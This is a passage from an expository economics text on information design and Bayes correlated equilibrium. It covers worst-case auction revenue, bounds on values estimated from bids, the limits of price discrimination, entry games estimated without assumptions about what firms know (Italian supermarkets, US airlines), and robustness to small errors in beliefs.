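If the bidders might not know even their own values, a much wider range of outcomes is possible. The lower bound on winning bids has the same form as before, with v replaced by the average of the losing bidders' values. With two bidders this average is the lower value, and the formula gives a minimum revenue of about 0.096. The seller can also get the whole surplus of 2/3 if the bidders know fairly precisely what the highest value is but not which of them has it, because they then compete away all their gains.

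The bidder with the lower value can also win every time. Suppose each bidder sees only the other's value and bids half of it. The bidder with the lower value then bids more and wins. These bids are an equilibrium because a bidder who bids b wins when his own value is below 2b, so the object is worth b to him on average when he wins, and he breaks even whatever he bids.

| Values and information | Revenue | Bidders' total gain |
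|---|---|---|
| Common value, both bidders know it | 1/2 | 0 |
| Common value, one bidder knows it | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Common value equal to the higher of two private signals | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Independent values, each bidder knows his own (textbook) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Independent values, each bidder knows only the other's | 1/3 | 0 |
| Independent values, information that minimises revenue | 0.096 | 0.571 |
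| Independent values, information that maximises revenue | 2/3 | 0 |

The range is much narrower if the analyst is sure that bidders know their own values. Each bidder can then secure some profit, so the seller cannot get the full 2/3. Syrgkanis and Tardos have shown that, with independent values, the total surplus is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what it would be if the bidder with the highest value always won. The lowest possible revenue is harder to find, and Bergemann and colleagues have a formula for it only when each bidder has two possible values.

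### From bids back to values

In three rows of the table, revenue is 1/3 and the two bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1/2. Someone who saw any number of bids from these auctions could not tell whether the object always went to the bidder who valued it more, always went to the bidder who valued it less, or was worth the same to both.

This is a problem for economists who use bids to estimate what objects are worth. In *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018) start instead from the bids and ask which distributions of values are consistent with them under some information structure.

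Suppose again that the value is common to both bidders. Let φ(b) be the observed frequency of each pair of bids b = (b₁, b₂). The unknowns are x(v|b), the probability that the object is worth v when the bids are b. Obedience requires, for each bidder i, each bid b* that he makes and each alternative b′, that

Σ φ(b) x(v|b) [uᵢ(b, v) − uᵢ(b′, bⱼ, v)] ≥ 0,

where bⱼ is the other bidder's bid and the sum runs over all values v and all pairs of bids in which i bids b*. The bracket is a known number. If a bidder offers 3 against a rival's 5 for something worth 8, for example, he gets nothing, while an offer of 6 would have given him 2, so the bracket is −2.

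Since φ is also known, the conditions are linear in x. The distribution of values is the sum of φ(b)x(v|b) over all pairs of bids, so its mean is also linear in x. Two linear programs therefore give the largest and smallest possible means. If no x satisfies the conditions, the analyst can reject the model. The bidders' information may vary from auction to auction, because a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

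For the bids that are uniform between 0 and 1/2, we can bound the mean value by hand using two of these conditions. Bidders do not lose money on average, so the mean value is at least the revenue of 1/3. The earlier inequality, with b set to the highest bid, gives 1/2 ≥ ½E[v] + ½ × 1/3, so the mean value is at most 2/3. The full linear program can only narrow this range.

The answer is much sharper if each bidder knows his own value and bids more when it is higher. A bidder who offers b must then have the value

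v = b + G(b)/g(b),

where G(b) is the probability, given his own bid, that his rival bids less than b, and g is the corresponding density. In this example the formula gives v = 2b exactly. It holds whatever the bidders know about each other, so here the analyst mainly needs to know whether they know their own values.

Tamer and colleagues apply the common-value version to auctions of drilling rights off Louisiana and Texas, using data that Hendricks and Porter studied in 1988. Of 3,036 tracts, 584 had exactly two bidders. The average bid was $991 per acre, with a standard deviation of $1,825. They removed a few auctions with bids above $20,000 and assumed that values follow a bell curve cut off at $0 and $40,000. At the usual confidence levels, the curve's mean is between $0 and about $4,000 per acre, and its standard deviation is between nearly $0 and $6,000. The mean and standard deviation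 describe the curve before it is cut off, so a mean of $0 still implies a positive average value.

This region is wide compared with an average bid of $991, so the analyst cannot tell whether a typical tract was worth little more than the bids for it or several times as much. Tamer and colleagues regard the region as fairly small, which it is compared with the $40,000 they allowed for.

This may be due less to uncertainty about information than to the limited number of auctions. In one simulation by Tamer and colleagues, a parameter has a true value of 4, and knowing the exact distribution of bids places it between 4.0 and 4.5. With 500 auctions the 95 per cent range is 3.0 to 5.5, and with only 100 it is 1.5 to 6.5. The application also treats all 584 tracts as draws from one distribution, although Tamer and colleagues show how to let the mean depend on a tract's characteristics. And it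 assumes that the companies were in equilibrium, which may not be true of bidding software that is still learning.

Bid data can still be very informative. If the winning bid were always $1,000 per acre, the mean value would also have to be $1,000. If the mean were lower, the companies would lose money, and if it were higher, a company could bid slightly more than $1,000 and win every time. The general lower bound on winning bids would allow a mean of almost $2,000 here, because it uses only part of what the analyst knows about the bids.

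### A monopolist who learns about buyers

In an auction, the analyst doesn't know what information the buyers have. When a monopolist sets a price, each buyer usually knows what the product is worth to him, and the analyst doesn't know what information the seller has. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, study how the gains from trade can be divided when the monopolist might have any kind of data about her customers.

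Suppose the product costs nothing to make and that a third of buyers value it at 1, a third at 2 and a third at 3. Each wants one unit. If everybody bought it, the total surplus would be 2 per buyer. A seller who knows only these proportions charges 2 and sells to two thirds of buyers, earning 4/3 per buyer. A price of 1 or 3 would earn only 1. The buyers' surplus averages 1/3, because the third of buyers who value the product at 3 pay 2.

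If the seller can divide the buyers into groups, she can charge each group a different price. In terms of Bayes correlated equilibrium, she is the only player who lacks information. The payoff state is a buyer's value, and her action is a price. Three limits apply whatever she knows. Her profit is at least 4/3, because she could ignore her data and charge everyone 2. Consumer surplus is at least 0, because no buyer pays more than his value. Profit and consumer surplus together cannot exceed 2. With consumer surplus on the horizontal axis and profit on the vertical axis, these limits form a triangle with corners at (0, 4/3), (2/3, 4/3) and (0, 2).

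Every point of this triangle is possible. The corner at (0, 2) is easy, since a seller who knows each buyer's value can charge exactly that. For the other two corners, imagine 18 buyers, six with each value, and divide them into three groups:

| Group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Most profitable prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 12 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 6 |
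| Z | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In group X, 12 buyers would buy at a price of 1, six at 2 and four at 3, so all three prices earn 12. To build the groups, we put as many buyers as possible into X in these proportions, which uses up the buyers with value 1. Repeating this with the remaining buyers gives Y, which uses up those with value 3. The three buyers left form Z.

The seller's total profit is 24, or 4/3 per buyer, the same as without any data, because 2 is among the best prices in every group. When a group has several best prices, she is indifferent between them, but the buyers prefer the lowest. The two remaining corners come from her choice among these prices. If she charges the lowest best price in each group (1, 2 and 2), everybody buys and the buyers' surplus is 12, or 2/3 each. If she charges the highest (3, 3 and 2), only nine people buy, each pays his full value and the buyers' surplus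 is 0.

All other points are mixtures. Suppose we want a profit of 1.5 and a consumer surplus of 0.3. The seller learns a buyer's exact value with probability 1/4, and otherwise learns only his group. When she learns only the group, she charges the lowest profit-maximizing price for that group with probability 0.6 and the highest with probability 0.4. Her profit is then ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 4/3 = 1.5, and the buyers' surplus is ¾ × 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.3.

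The general proof in the 2013 working paper by Bergemann and colleagues uses the same idea. Any market in which a given price is optimal can be split into groups in which the seller is indifferent between that price and every other value present in the group. A seller who faces these groups earns only what she would have earned without data, and the buyers' surplus depends on which of these prices she charges.

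The 2015 article also claimed that one group for each price is always enough. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) shows that this is wrong under the article's own definition, which identifies a group by its mix of buyers. Suppose that values of 1 and 2 are equally common and the seller, who is indifferent between the two prices, charges each half the time. Sorting the buyers by price produces two groups with the same mix, which count as one group under the definition. Kuwahara fixes this by also labelling each group with its price. The result about the triangle is unaffected. Even under the old definition, one group per price is enough to reach the whole triangle unless a seller without data would be indifferent between all the buyers' values as prices. With values of 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, for example, she strictly prefers a price of 2, so one group per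 price is enough.

An analyst who knows only the demand for a product therefore cannot say whether a seller's data about customers will help or harm them. In this example, customers' surplus could rise from 1/3 to 2/3 or fall to zero, and the seller could serve anywhere from half the buyers to all of them. Earlier economists reached more definite conclusions by making assumptions about the groups of customers. Arthur Pigou showed in 1920 that if there are two groups with linear demand, and the seller would serve both at a single price, charging them different prices leaves output unchanged and lowers total surplus.

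The best outcome for buyers may be hard to bring about. A platform that held the data and wanted to help its customers would have to put some of those with value 3 in group X, where they pay 1, and others in group Y, where they pay 2. Customers who understood this would have a reason to hide from the platform how much they are willing to pay. A smaller difficulty is that the seller must be willing to choose the lowest of several equally profitable prices. Moving a few high-value buyers out of group X would solve this by making 1 the single most profitable price there, and would reduce the buyers' surplus only slightly.

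The result is also weaker when the seller can offer several quantities or products. Bergemann and colleagues find that if she can offer different quantities at different prices, the range of outcomes remains large but no longer fills the triangle. In *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, Haghpanah and Siegel (2021) consider a seller with several products. They find that buyers can get the entire gain from better information, in every market with a given set of buyer types, if and only if it is always optimal for the seller to offer only her best product.

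### Choosing the auction for the worst information

In the oil example, a first-price auction might bring in only a third of the tract's average value. Adding bidders raises this minimum, but not by very much. With N bidders and a uniform common value, the formula of Bergemann and colleagues gives a minimum revenue of (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of the average value, which is 47 per cent with ten bidders and always below 50 per cent. A seller who cannot find out what the bidders know may therefore prefer different auction rules.

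Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, look for the auction rules that maximize guaranteed profit, which is the lowest profit across all information structures and equilibria. They assume that the seller knows the distribution of the common value and that bidders can always choose a bid that cannot lose them money. The best rules are those of a proportional auction. In simple cases, each bid is like an order for a quantity of the good. The seller fills every order and keeps the rest if the orders total less than the supply, and otherwise divides the supply in proportion to the orders. Everyone pays the same price per unit, which depends only on the total ordered. For a single object, the quantities are probabilities of winning it.

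With two bidders, a uniform common value and no production cost, this auction guarantees the seller at least 56 per cent of the average value, compared with 33 per cent for a first-price auction. Brooks and Du prove that no other auction has a higher guarantee by finding an information structure under which no auction can earn more than this one guarantees. As the number of bidders, N, grows, the guarantee approaches the average value minus the cost of production, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. This remains true even if the seller is somewhat wrong about the distribution of values.

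To get this guarantee, the seller has to keep some goods when orders are low, even though the bidders value them and they may have cost her nothing to make. She also gives up the chance to tailor the auction to what the bidders know. McAfee, McMillan and Reny showed that when the bidders' signals are correlated, a seller who knows the exact correlation can take almost all of the surplus by making the bidders bet on each other's information. But the bidders would have to understand the bets. Proportional auctions are also unusual in practice. The closest real example Brooks and Du found is the voucher auctions that privatised Soviet state assets in the 1990s.

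Researchers at first found such rules one case at a time. *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (Brooks and Du, 2024) provides a more systematic method based on two linear programs. One computes a guarantee that the designer can achieve, and the other computes an upper limit on all guarantees. In the paper's applications to auctions, trade between one buyer and one seller, and public spending, the two numbers are equal, so the guarantee is the best possible.

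It is odd to assume that the seller knows nothing about the bidders' information when the bidders all know how that information arises, because she could ask them. Brooks and Du reply that the information structure is only a way to describe behaviour, and that real bidders could not state their higher-order beliefs even if they wanted to. They also concede that assuming total ignorance is as extreme as assuming exact knowledge.

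*Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025), their more recent defence, puts more weight on whether the rules are simple and whether they still work well in situations they weren't designed for. A guarantee partly addresses the second concern, because it sets a minimum revenue for every information structure. But that minimum is less useful to a seller who already knows something about the bidders. For example, if she knows that their only information is the same geological survey, an ordinary first-price auction will earn her the tract's full average value.

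## Entry by competing firms: estimating a game without assuming what firms know

A bid is an amount of money, so even a single auction reveals something about what the bidders expected. But economists who study which firms operate in which markets usually see only whether each firm is there. They want to estimate how profitable a market is for each firm, and how much of that profit the firm loses when a rival also enters. Their estimates depend on what they assume the firms knew about each other.

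Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020) illustrate this in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* with two firms that might enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. The amount each firm would earn if it entered alone is drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. If both enter, each earns d less than it would alone. Each firm knows d and what it would earn alone. The analyst wants to infer d but sees only how often neither, one or both firms enter across many such markets.

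Suppose the true value of d is 0.5. If each firm also knows what the other could earn, and neither randomises, both enter only when each would earn more than 0.5 alone, which happens in ¼ × ¼, or 6.25 per cent, of markets. If each firm knows only its own earnings, it enters when it would earn more than 0.2 alone, because the other firm then enters with probability 0.4 and the expected loss from competition is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both enter in 0.4², or 16 per cent, of markets, and in some of these a firm loses money because it did not know that the other would enter.

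Suppose an analyst sees both firms in 16 per cent of markets. If he correctly assumes that each firm knows only its own earnings, he will conclude that d is 0.5. If he instead assumes complete information, he will think that in 16 per cent of markets each firm would earn more than d if it were alone, which requires d = 0.2. He then attributes to weak competition what is due to the firms not knowing each other's earnings. The opposite error is larger here. If d is 0.5 and the firms know everything, both enter in 6.25 per cent of markets, and an analyst who assumes that they know only their own earnings will conclude that d is 2.

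He could notice the mistake in a game this simple, because neither firm enters in 25 per cent of markets when information is complete, compared with 36 per cent when each firm knows only its own earnings. But an applied model has many more parameters, and these can adjust and hide a wrong assumption about information.

### Bounds from 160 towns

With Bayes correlated equilibrium, the analyst doesn't have to choose between these assumptions. We can solve a smaller game by hand to see how the obedience conditions limit d.

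Two chains, A and B, might each open a store in any of 160 towns. Chain A has a good site in half of the towns, and a store there earns 1 if B stays out. In the other towns A would lose money whatever B did. The same is true of B. The chains' sites are unrelated, so both have a good site in 40 towns, only A has one in 40, only B in 40 and neither in 40. If both open in the same town, each earns 1 − d there. Each chain knows its own sites and may know more. The analyst knows all this except for d and what else the chains know, and he sees the following numbers of towns:

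| | B opens | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 10 | 30 |
| **A stays out** | 30 | 90 |

Chain A opened in 40 towns. It gained 1 in each, minus d in the 10 where B also opened. Opening must have been worthwhile on average, so 40 − 10d ≥ 0, and d is at most 4.

Chain A also left 40 good sites unused. Opening on all of them would have earned 40, minus d for each of these towns in which B opened, and this total cannot be positive. The analyst does not observe the number of such towns but can bound it. Both chains had good sites in 40 towns and both opened in 10 of them, so there are at most 30 towns in which one chain opened while the other left a good site unused. At least one of the chains therefore left a good site unused in no more than 15 towns where its rival opened. That chain's condition requires 40 − 15d ≤ 0, so d is at least 2.67.

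Each value of d from 2.67 to 4 is consistent with some information structure. At d = 4, the chains may know only about their own sites. Each expects to find the other in a quarter of towns, so opening on a good site is worth 1 − 4/4 = 0, and it is willing to use half of its good sites. At d = 2.67, each chain must have some information about where the other will open. B opens in 15 of the 40 towns where A leaves a good site unused, compared with 10 of the 40 where A opens. Complete information does not fit the table at any d. A chain that knew it had the only good site in town would always open, so at least 80 towns would have exactly one store, but only 60 do.

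The same conditions can lead the analyst to reject the model. Suppose that both chains opened in 32 towns, each opened alone in 32, and 64 had no store. The condition for opening would require d to be at most 2, and the condition for staying out would require it to be at least 4. No value of d meets both conditions, whatever the chains know, so the analyst would have to give up another assumption, perhaps that the chains' good sites are unrelated.

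In their own two-firm game, Magnolfi and Roncoroni generate entry frequencies with d = 0.5 under three information structures and then estimate d under different assumptions:

| Analyst's assumption | Firms really know both firms' earnings | One firm really knows both, the other only its own | Each really knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know everything | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| One firm knows everything | 0.72–0.82 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.26–0.29 |
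| Each knows only its own earnings | no value fits | no value fits | 0.50 |
| Each knows at least its own earnings (BCE) | 0.47–1 | 0.31–1 | 0.33–1 |

The first three rows use only the frequency with which both firms enter, and the search stops at d = 1. Whenever the analyst assumes the firms know more than they do, his estimate is too low. The BCE range always contains the true value, but it has no upper limit below 1, so the analyst learns little except that competition matters.

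### What makes the range narrower

In the linear model with many players, an analyst could not tell whether players wanted to conform, even with perfect data on actions and the state. Entry data are often more helpful because they include a market characteristic that affects one firm's profit but not the other's. Suppose that some markets are in Carrefour's home region, where it is almost certain to enter, and others are very far away, where it is almost certain to stay out. A rival's entry decisions then depend on what it would earn with competition in the first group and what it would earn alone in the second. The rival can predict Carrefour's choice in both groups without information about Carrefour's profit, so the analyst can measure the effect of competition without assuming what the rival knows about that profit.

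If such characteristics vary without limit, Magnolfi and Roncoroni prove that d has only one possible value. Limited variation also narrows the range of possible values. In their simulation, competition reduces profit by 1 and the data come from firms with complete information. When each characteristic takes the values −1, 0 and 1, the range for d is 0.82 to 2.19. When the firm-specific characteristics take the values −3, 0 and 3 instead, it narrows to 0.88 to 1.06.

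The correlation between the firms' unobserved earnings is harder to estimate. In another simulation the true correlation is 0.8, and the BCE conditions put it between 0.12 and 0.8. The range is wide because the conditions allow for two explanations of why firms enter the same markets. Both firms may find those markets profitable for reasons the analyst does not see, or they may have seen the same news.

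### Supermarkets and malls in Italy

Paul Grieco had already relaxed the usual assumptions in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (2014), a study of American grocery stores. Grieco allowed firms to have a mixture of public and private information of a particular form, and found that stricter assumptions could give misleading forecasts of a policy's effects. Magnolfi and Roncoroni allow any information beyond a stated minimum, and it may differ across markets and firms. The figures below are from their working paper; the journal version came out in 2023.

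They apply the method to supermarkets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013. They divide the area into 484 local markets, leave out the largest cities and count only stores of at least 1,500 square metres. The players are three groups of companies: the cooperatives Coop and Conad, independent Italian groups such as Esselunga, and the French multinationals Auchan and Carrefour. Each group either has a store in a market or doesn't. Of the markets, 63 have a large mall, meaning one with at least 50 shops, including a grocery store. Critics say such malls drive out local supermarkets, while others argue that they attract customers to the area.

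The minimum assumption is that each group knows its own profits and the distribution of the others'. This seems reasonable, because local authorities often negotiate privately with a chain about the roads or car parks it must build. To test a set of parameter values, Magnolfi and Roncoroni let each group's unobserved profit take ten values and use a computer to search for a BCE that matches the observed frequencies of entry. There are eight combinations of entry decisions and 1,000 combinations of unobserved profits, so the computer has to find 8,000 probabilities for each kind of market.

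The table gives their 95 per cent confidence ranges, measured in standard deviations of the part of a group's profit that the analyst cannot observe.

| | BCE | Complete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on rivals' profits when this group enters** | | |
| Cooperatives | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 |
| Italian groups | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 |
| French groups | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 |
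| **Effect of a large mall on this group's profit** | | |
| Cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 |
| Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 |
| French groups | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 |
| **Correlation of unobserved profits** | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.99 |

Assuming complete information makes competition between supermarkets look milder, as it does in the two-firm game. It also makes the groups' unobserved profits look almost perfectly correlated, because it leaves few other explanations for why they enter the same markets. An analyst can mistake shared information for a sign that some towns are profitable for every group, just as shared information can be misread in de Paula and Tang's test.

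Magnolfi and Roncoroni also estimate a model in which groups know only their own profits. It implies that French supermarkets raise their rivals' profits, which is hard to believe. But the model also assumes that the groups' unobserved profits are unrelated, so the assumption about information may not be the only reason for this result.

Complete information is one of the information structures that BCE allows, so in theory each range in the second column should lie inside the corresponding range in the first, but several do not. Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that this could be due to chance variation in a sample of 484 markets, or that the assumption of complete information may not fit the data, in which case its estimates are only the parameter values at which it fits least badly.

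For competition between the groups, the ranges in the first column are between about 1.8 and 4 times as wide as those under complete information. All three still exclude zero by a clear margin, so an analyst can say that each group's entry lowers its rivals' profit by more than one standard deviation of unobserved profit, whatever else the groups know. The results for malls are less useful, because even the sign of the effect is uncertain. Magnolfi and Roncoroni conclude that malls compete less with supermarkets than supermarkets do with each other, but the separate ranges overlap and so do not establish this on their own.

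### Forecasts when the firms' information stays the same

Magnolfi and Roncoroni ask what would happen if a regulation kept malls out of small markets. They remove the mall from each of the eight markets that have a mall and no supermarket, calculate the highest probability that at least two groups would enter, and average it over the eight. This average rises by 7 to 40 percentage points under complete information, which looks like a good argument for the regulation, but under BCE the change could be anywhere from −42 to +24 points.

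Part of that range comes from allowing the groups to have any information before the mall disappears and entirely different information afterwards, which is probably too permissive. In *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022) show how to keep the information the same without knowing what it is.

The investor from the second section gained 0.6 from each good project and lost 1 on each bad one, and the two kinds were equally common. Suppose the analyst has seen him invest in every good project and 20 per cent of the bad ones, which is 60 per cent of all projects. The gain from a good project then falls to 0.4. If the investor's information could also change, he might invest in anywhere from none to 70 per cent of the projects.

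If his information stays the same, the range is much smaller. He will not take on anything new, because everything he used to turn down was bad. He may drop some of the projects he used to accept, but only if those would no longer be profitable on average, which requires 0.4 times the number of good projects he drops to be no more than the number of bad ones he drops. The bad projects he used to accept were 10 per cent of the total, so the good ones he drops are at most 25 per cent. He therefore drops at most 35 of the original 60 percentage points, and the forecast is that he invests in 25 to 60 per cent of projects, compared with 0 to 70 if his information can change. If the gain had risen to 0.9 instead, he would have kept investing in the same 60 per cent, whereas with changing information the range would be 0 to 95.

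In general, the unknowns are the joint probabilities of the state, the actions in the old game and the actions in the new one. The probabilities of the actions in the old game must match the data. Obedience must hold in both games given each pair of recommendations a player could receive, because both recommendations come from the same signal. Bergemann and colleagues show that with finitely many states, players and actions, a finite list of linear inequalities describes the forecast, however complicated the information might be.

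Whether to hold players' information fixed depends on the policy. Removing a mall should not change what Carrefour knows about Esselunga's costs. But a change in auction rules may give bidders a reason to gather different information, and Tamer and colleagues let bidders' information vary freely when they forecast revenue under new rules.

For the Italian supermarkets, the gain in precision is modest. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni set the parameters at their best-fitting values and hold information fixed, the forecast ranges become about 20 per cent narrower on average, and more than 60 per cent narrower in the best case. The change in the highest probability of two or more entrants is almost as uncertain as before, ranging from −41 to +21 points. The forecast number of entrants is more informative, because in most of the eight markets both the lowest and the highest possible number fall when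 the mall is removed. The actual number could still rise, since the ranges with and without the mall overlap, but the data do not clearly support a policy that seemed favourable when complete information was assumed.

Data from more markets would still leave the forecast ranges wide. If Magnolfi and Roncoroni treat the best-fitting parameters as certain, the ranges shrink by only about 30 per cent when information can change and 40 per cent when it cannot. Most of the width comes from the many kinds of information, and many equilibria, that are consistent with the same parameters.

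### Testing whether an airline knows more than its rivals

Because the BCE set shrinks as the players' initial information improves, an analyst could get narrower ranges by assuming that firms know more than their own profits. The analyst can also test such an assumption. If the observed frequencies lie outside the BCE set for a given minimum of information, the firms do not have that minimum.

*Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (January 2026 version) applies this to US airlines. A large airline concentrates its flights at a few hub airports, which lowers its costs and attracts customers. It might also learn more than its competitors about how profitable each route is. The data cover 1,810 markets with a hub at one or both ends in the first quarter of 2019. The players are the major airline with the hub, the other major airlines, and a group of low-cost and regional carriers.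 The hypothesis is that the hub airline knows at least every player's unobserved profits, and the others know at least their own.

The test measures how far the observed frequencies of entry are from the nearest BCE prediction under this hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the distance is too large to be due to chance. It is run separately for each of 16 types of market. Running 16 tests raises the chance of a false rejection, so each has to meet a stricter standard than a single test would. The test rejects the hypothesis for two types under the strictest correction and for seven under a less conservative one. All of these are large markets or markets where the hub airline has a strong presence, which is where one might have expected that airline to know most.

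So hub airlines probably do not know their rivals' profits as well as the hypothesis assumes. They may still know more than their rivals do, because the test rejects only the extreme case in which they know everything. The test did not reject the hypothesis for the other nine types, but this does not show that hub airlines know everything there, since a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis. A rejection could also mean that another part of the model is wrong, such as the assumption that all low-cost and regional carriers act as a single player.

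### Firms that can see each other's choices

Another way to narrow the set is to assume more about how the firms reach their decisions. In a BCE, a firm chooses without seeing what the others do, and it may later regret its choice. In the two-firm game with private information, some firms entered and lost money. Restaurants in that position could have noticed the competitor across the street and closed.

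Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, therefore proposes a stricter concept, Bayes stable equilibrium. The mediator publicly announces the whole list of actions, and each player must be willing to play his own action after seeing everyone else's. In Chicken this would rule out (Yield, Yield). The players' initial information can still be anything above a stated minimum.

Firms also learn from their rivals' choices. The founder of Tully's, a coffee chain, said the chain used to open across the street from every Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. In a stable outcome, each firm has already drawn such conclusions from its rivals' choices and still does not want to change its own.

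Stability can rule out every value of d, as it does in the example with 160 towns. There, 120 towns have at least one good site. If one of them had no store, a chain with a good site there would see this and open one. All 120 would therefore need a store, but only 70 have one. A chain that knows its own site and sees the other chain's decision has nothing left to be uncertain about, so the stable outcomes are the same as the Nash equilibria under complete information in which nobody randomises.

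Koh finds the same problem in data on where McDonald's and Burger King have restaurants in the United States. Under some popular assumptions about what the two companies know, no parameter values fit. With no assumption about what they know, the set of values that fit is too large to be informative. Koh gets better results from a compromise, which assumes that McDonald's knows the unobserved part of its own profit, while Burger King may know nothing about the unobserved part of its own and may learn from where McDonald's has opened.

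Under the same assumptions about information, the volume of the set of parameter values is at most 5 per cent of its volume with BCE. Koh calculates this volume by multiplying together the widths of the ranges for all the parameters. With ten parameters, for example, it would fall to 5 per cent if each range became only about 26 per cent narrower.

The extra precision also depends on the assumption that firms could easily have reversed their decisions. Koh treats the cost of doing so as negligible compared with long-run profits. This is more plausible for a burger restaurant than for a large supermarket, which a chain may keep open for years after learning that building it was a mistake.

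## When the analyst is only slightly wrong about beliefs

In the entry studies, the analyst had to allow for a very wide range of extra information because he did not want to assume exactly what the firms knew. In other cases, an analyst may have good reason to think that his model of the players' beliefs is almost right, for example because he has surveyed the players. BCE is then too permissive, since it includes outcomes in which the players know the payoff state for certain. The Bayes Nash equilibria of his model may be too restrictive, because a small error in the model can lead to behaviour far from all of them. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) gives an example.

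### A game in which every choice looks equally good

Eve and Frank each choose left or right. In the match state, each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. In the differ state, each gets 1 if they choose different sides and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely, and in the analyst's model neither player learns anything about them. Whatever they choose, each gets 1 in one state and 0 in the other, so each expects 1/2. Neither can gain by switching, so every pair of strategies is a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

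Now suppose that the true game also has a third state, with a probability of 0.01. In that state, Eve gets 1 from left and 0 from right whatever Frank does, and Frank gets 1 if he chooses a different side from her. Chance draws a number n, which is 0 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.01 × 0.99, 2 with probability 0.01 × 0.99², and so on. The third state occurs if n is 0, the match state if n is odd, and the differ state if n is 2, 4, 6 and so on. As in the email game, each player learns n only roughly, and their signals overlap:

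| n | State | Eve's signal | Frank's signal | Eve chooses | Frank chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | third | 0 | 0 or 1 | left | right |
| 1 | match | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | right | right |
| 2 | differ | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | right | left |
| 3 | match | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | left | left |
| 4 | differ | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 | left | right |
| 5 | match | 5 or 6 | 4 or 5 | right | right |

The last two columns follow from eliminating one bad choice at a time. If Eve sees 0, left is better for her whatever Frank does. If Frank sees "0 or 1", he gives n = 0 a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or 0.5025. When n = 0, Eve chooses left and Frank wants to differ from her, so right succeeds with probability at least 0.5025. Left can succeed only if n = 1, which has probability 0.4975, so he chooses right.

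If Eve sees "1 or 2", she gives n = 1 a probability of 0.5025. At n = 1 the state is match and Frank chooses right, so she chooses right. If Frank sees "2 or 3", n = 2 is slightly more likely. At n = 2 the state is differ and Eve chooses right, so he chooses left. If Eve sees "3 or 4", n = 3 is more likely. At n = 3 the state is match and Frank chooses left, so she chooses left. From there the choices repeat every four numbers.

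This is the only equilibrium, and both players get 1 in every row of the table. But their beliefs are almost the same as in the analyst's model. Unless n is 0 or 1, each player assigns probability 0.5025 to one of the match and differ states and 0.4975 to the other. As the third state becomes rarer, these probabilities approach one half. In the limit, the players choose left-left and right-right equally often in the match state, and left-right and right-left equally often in the differ state.

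No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the analyst's model is close to this. The players in that model know nothing about the state, so they choose the same side equally often in the match state and the differ state, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2.

### Correlation that tells neither player anything

A mediator could produce the limit outcome with a fair coin. He tells Eve the result, and he tells Frank the same result in the match state and the opposite one in the differ state. Each chooses left if told heads and right if told tails. This always gives them 1, the most they can get, so they are willing to obey. As with the coin that Ann and Bob saw in the second section, neither player learns anything about the state from his or her own result alone.

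In general, a recommendation rule σ is belief-invariant if the probability of recommending aᵢ to player i depends only on his own signal tᵢ:

σ(aᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = σᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ).

A belief-invariant BCE is an obedient rule with this property. Suppose instead that Eve always chose left and a mediator told Frank to choose left in the match state and right in the differ state. Both players would again get 1. This rule is also a BCE, but it is not belief-invariant, because Frank would learn the state from his recommendation.

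Belief-invariance implies that Eve's choices, taken alone, are unrelated to the state, and so are Frank's. An observer would have to record both players' choices to notice that they were doing better than chance.

An analyst can easily overlook such a coin, even if he describes the players' beliefs perfectly. After either result, Eve thinks that the states are equally likely, that Frank thinks so too, that he thinks she thinks so, and so on. Game theorists call this endless list of beliefs a belief hierarchy. The coin gives Eve two types with the same hierarchy, so a model that records only hierarchies combines them into one.

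Qingmin Liu showed in 2015 that these two parts of a player's type can always be separated. Any information structure is equivalent to one in which different types have different hierarchies, combined with a correlating device that gives no single player new information about the state or the others' types. The belief-invariant BCE of the analyst's model are therefore exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when the players have the hierarchies in his model and possibly a correlating device. They are the natural predictions for an analyst who trusts his account of beliefs but cannot rule out such a device.

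This still leaves a wide range. In Eve and Frank's game, a belief-invariant BCE can give each player anything from 1/2 to 1. To narrow the range, Morris and Ui ask which equilibria survive small errors in the analyst's model. They call a belief-invariant BCE robust if every game close enough to the model has a belief-invariant BCE close to the original one. We will call such an equilibrium locally robust, to avoid confusion with robust predictions. In a nearby game, the players almost always have the same payoffs as in the model and beliefs close to those in the model.

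### Small errors about payoffs that seem certain

The question goes back to Kajii and Morris, who considered an analyst whose model has complete information. They count a game as nearby if, with high probability, each player knows that his payoffs are those in the model. A Nash equilibrium is robust if every nearby game has a Bayes Nash equilibrium with almost the same distribution of actions.

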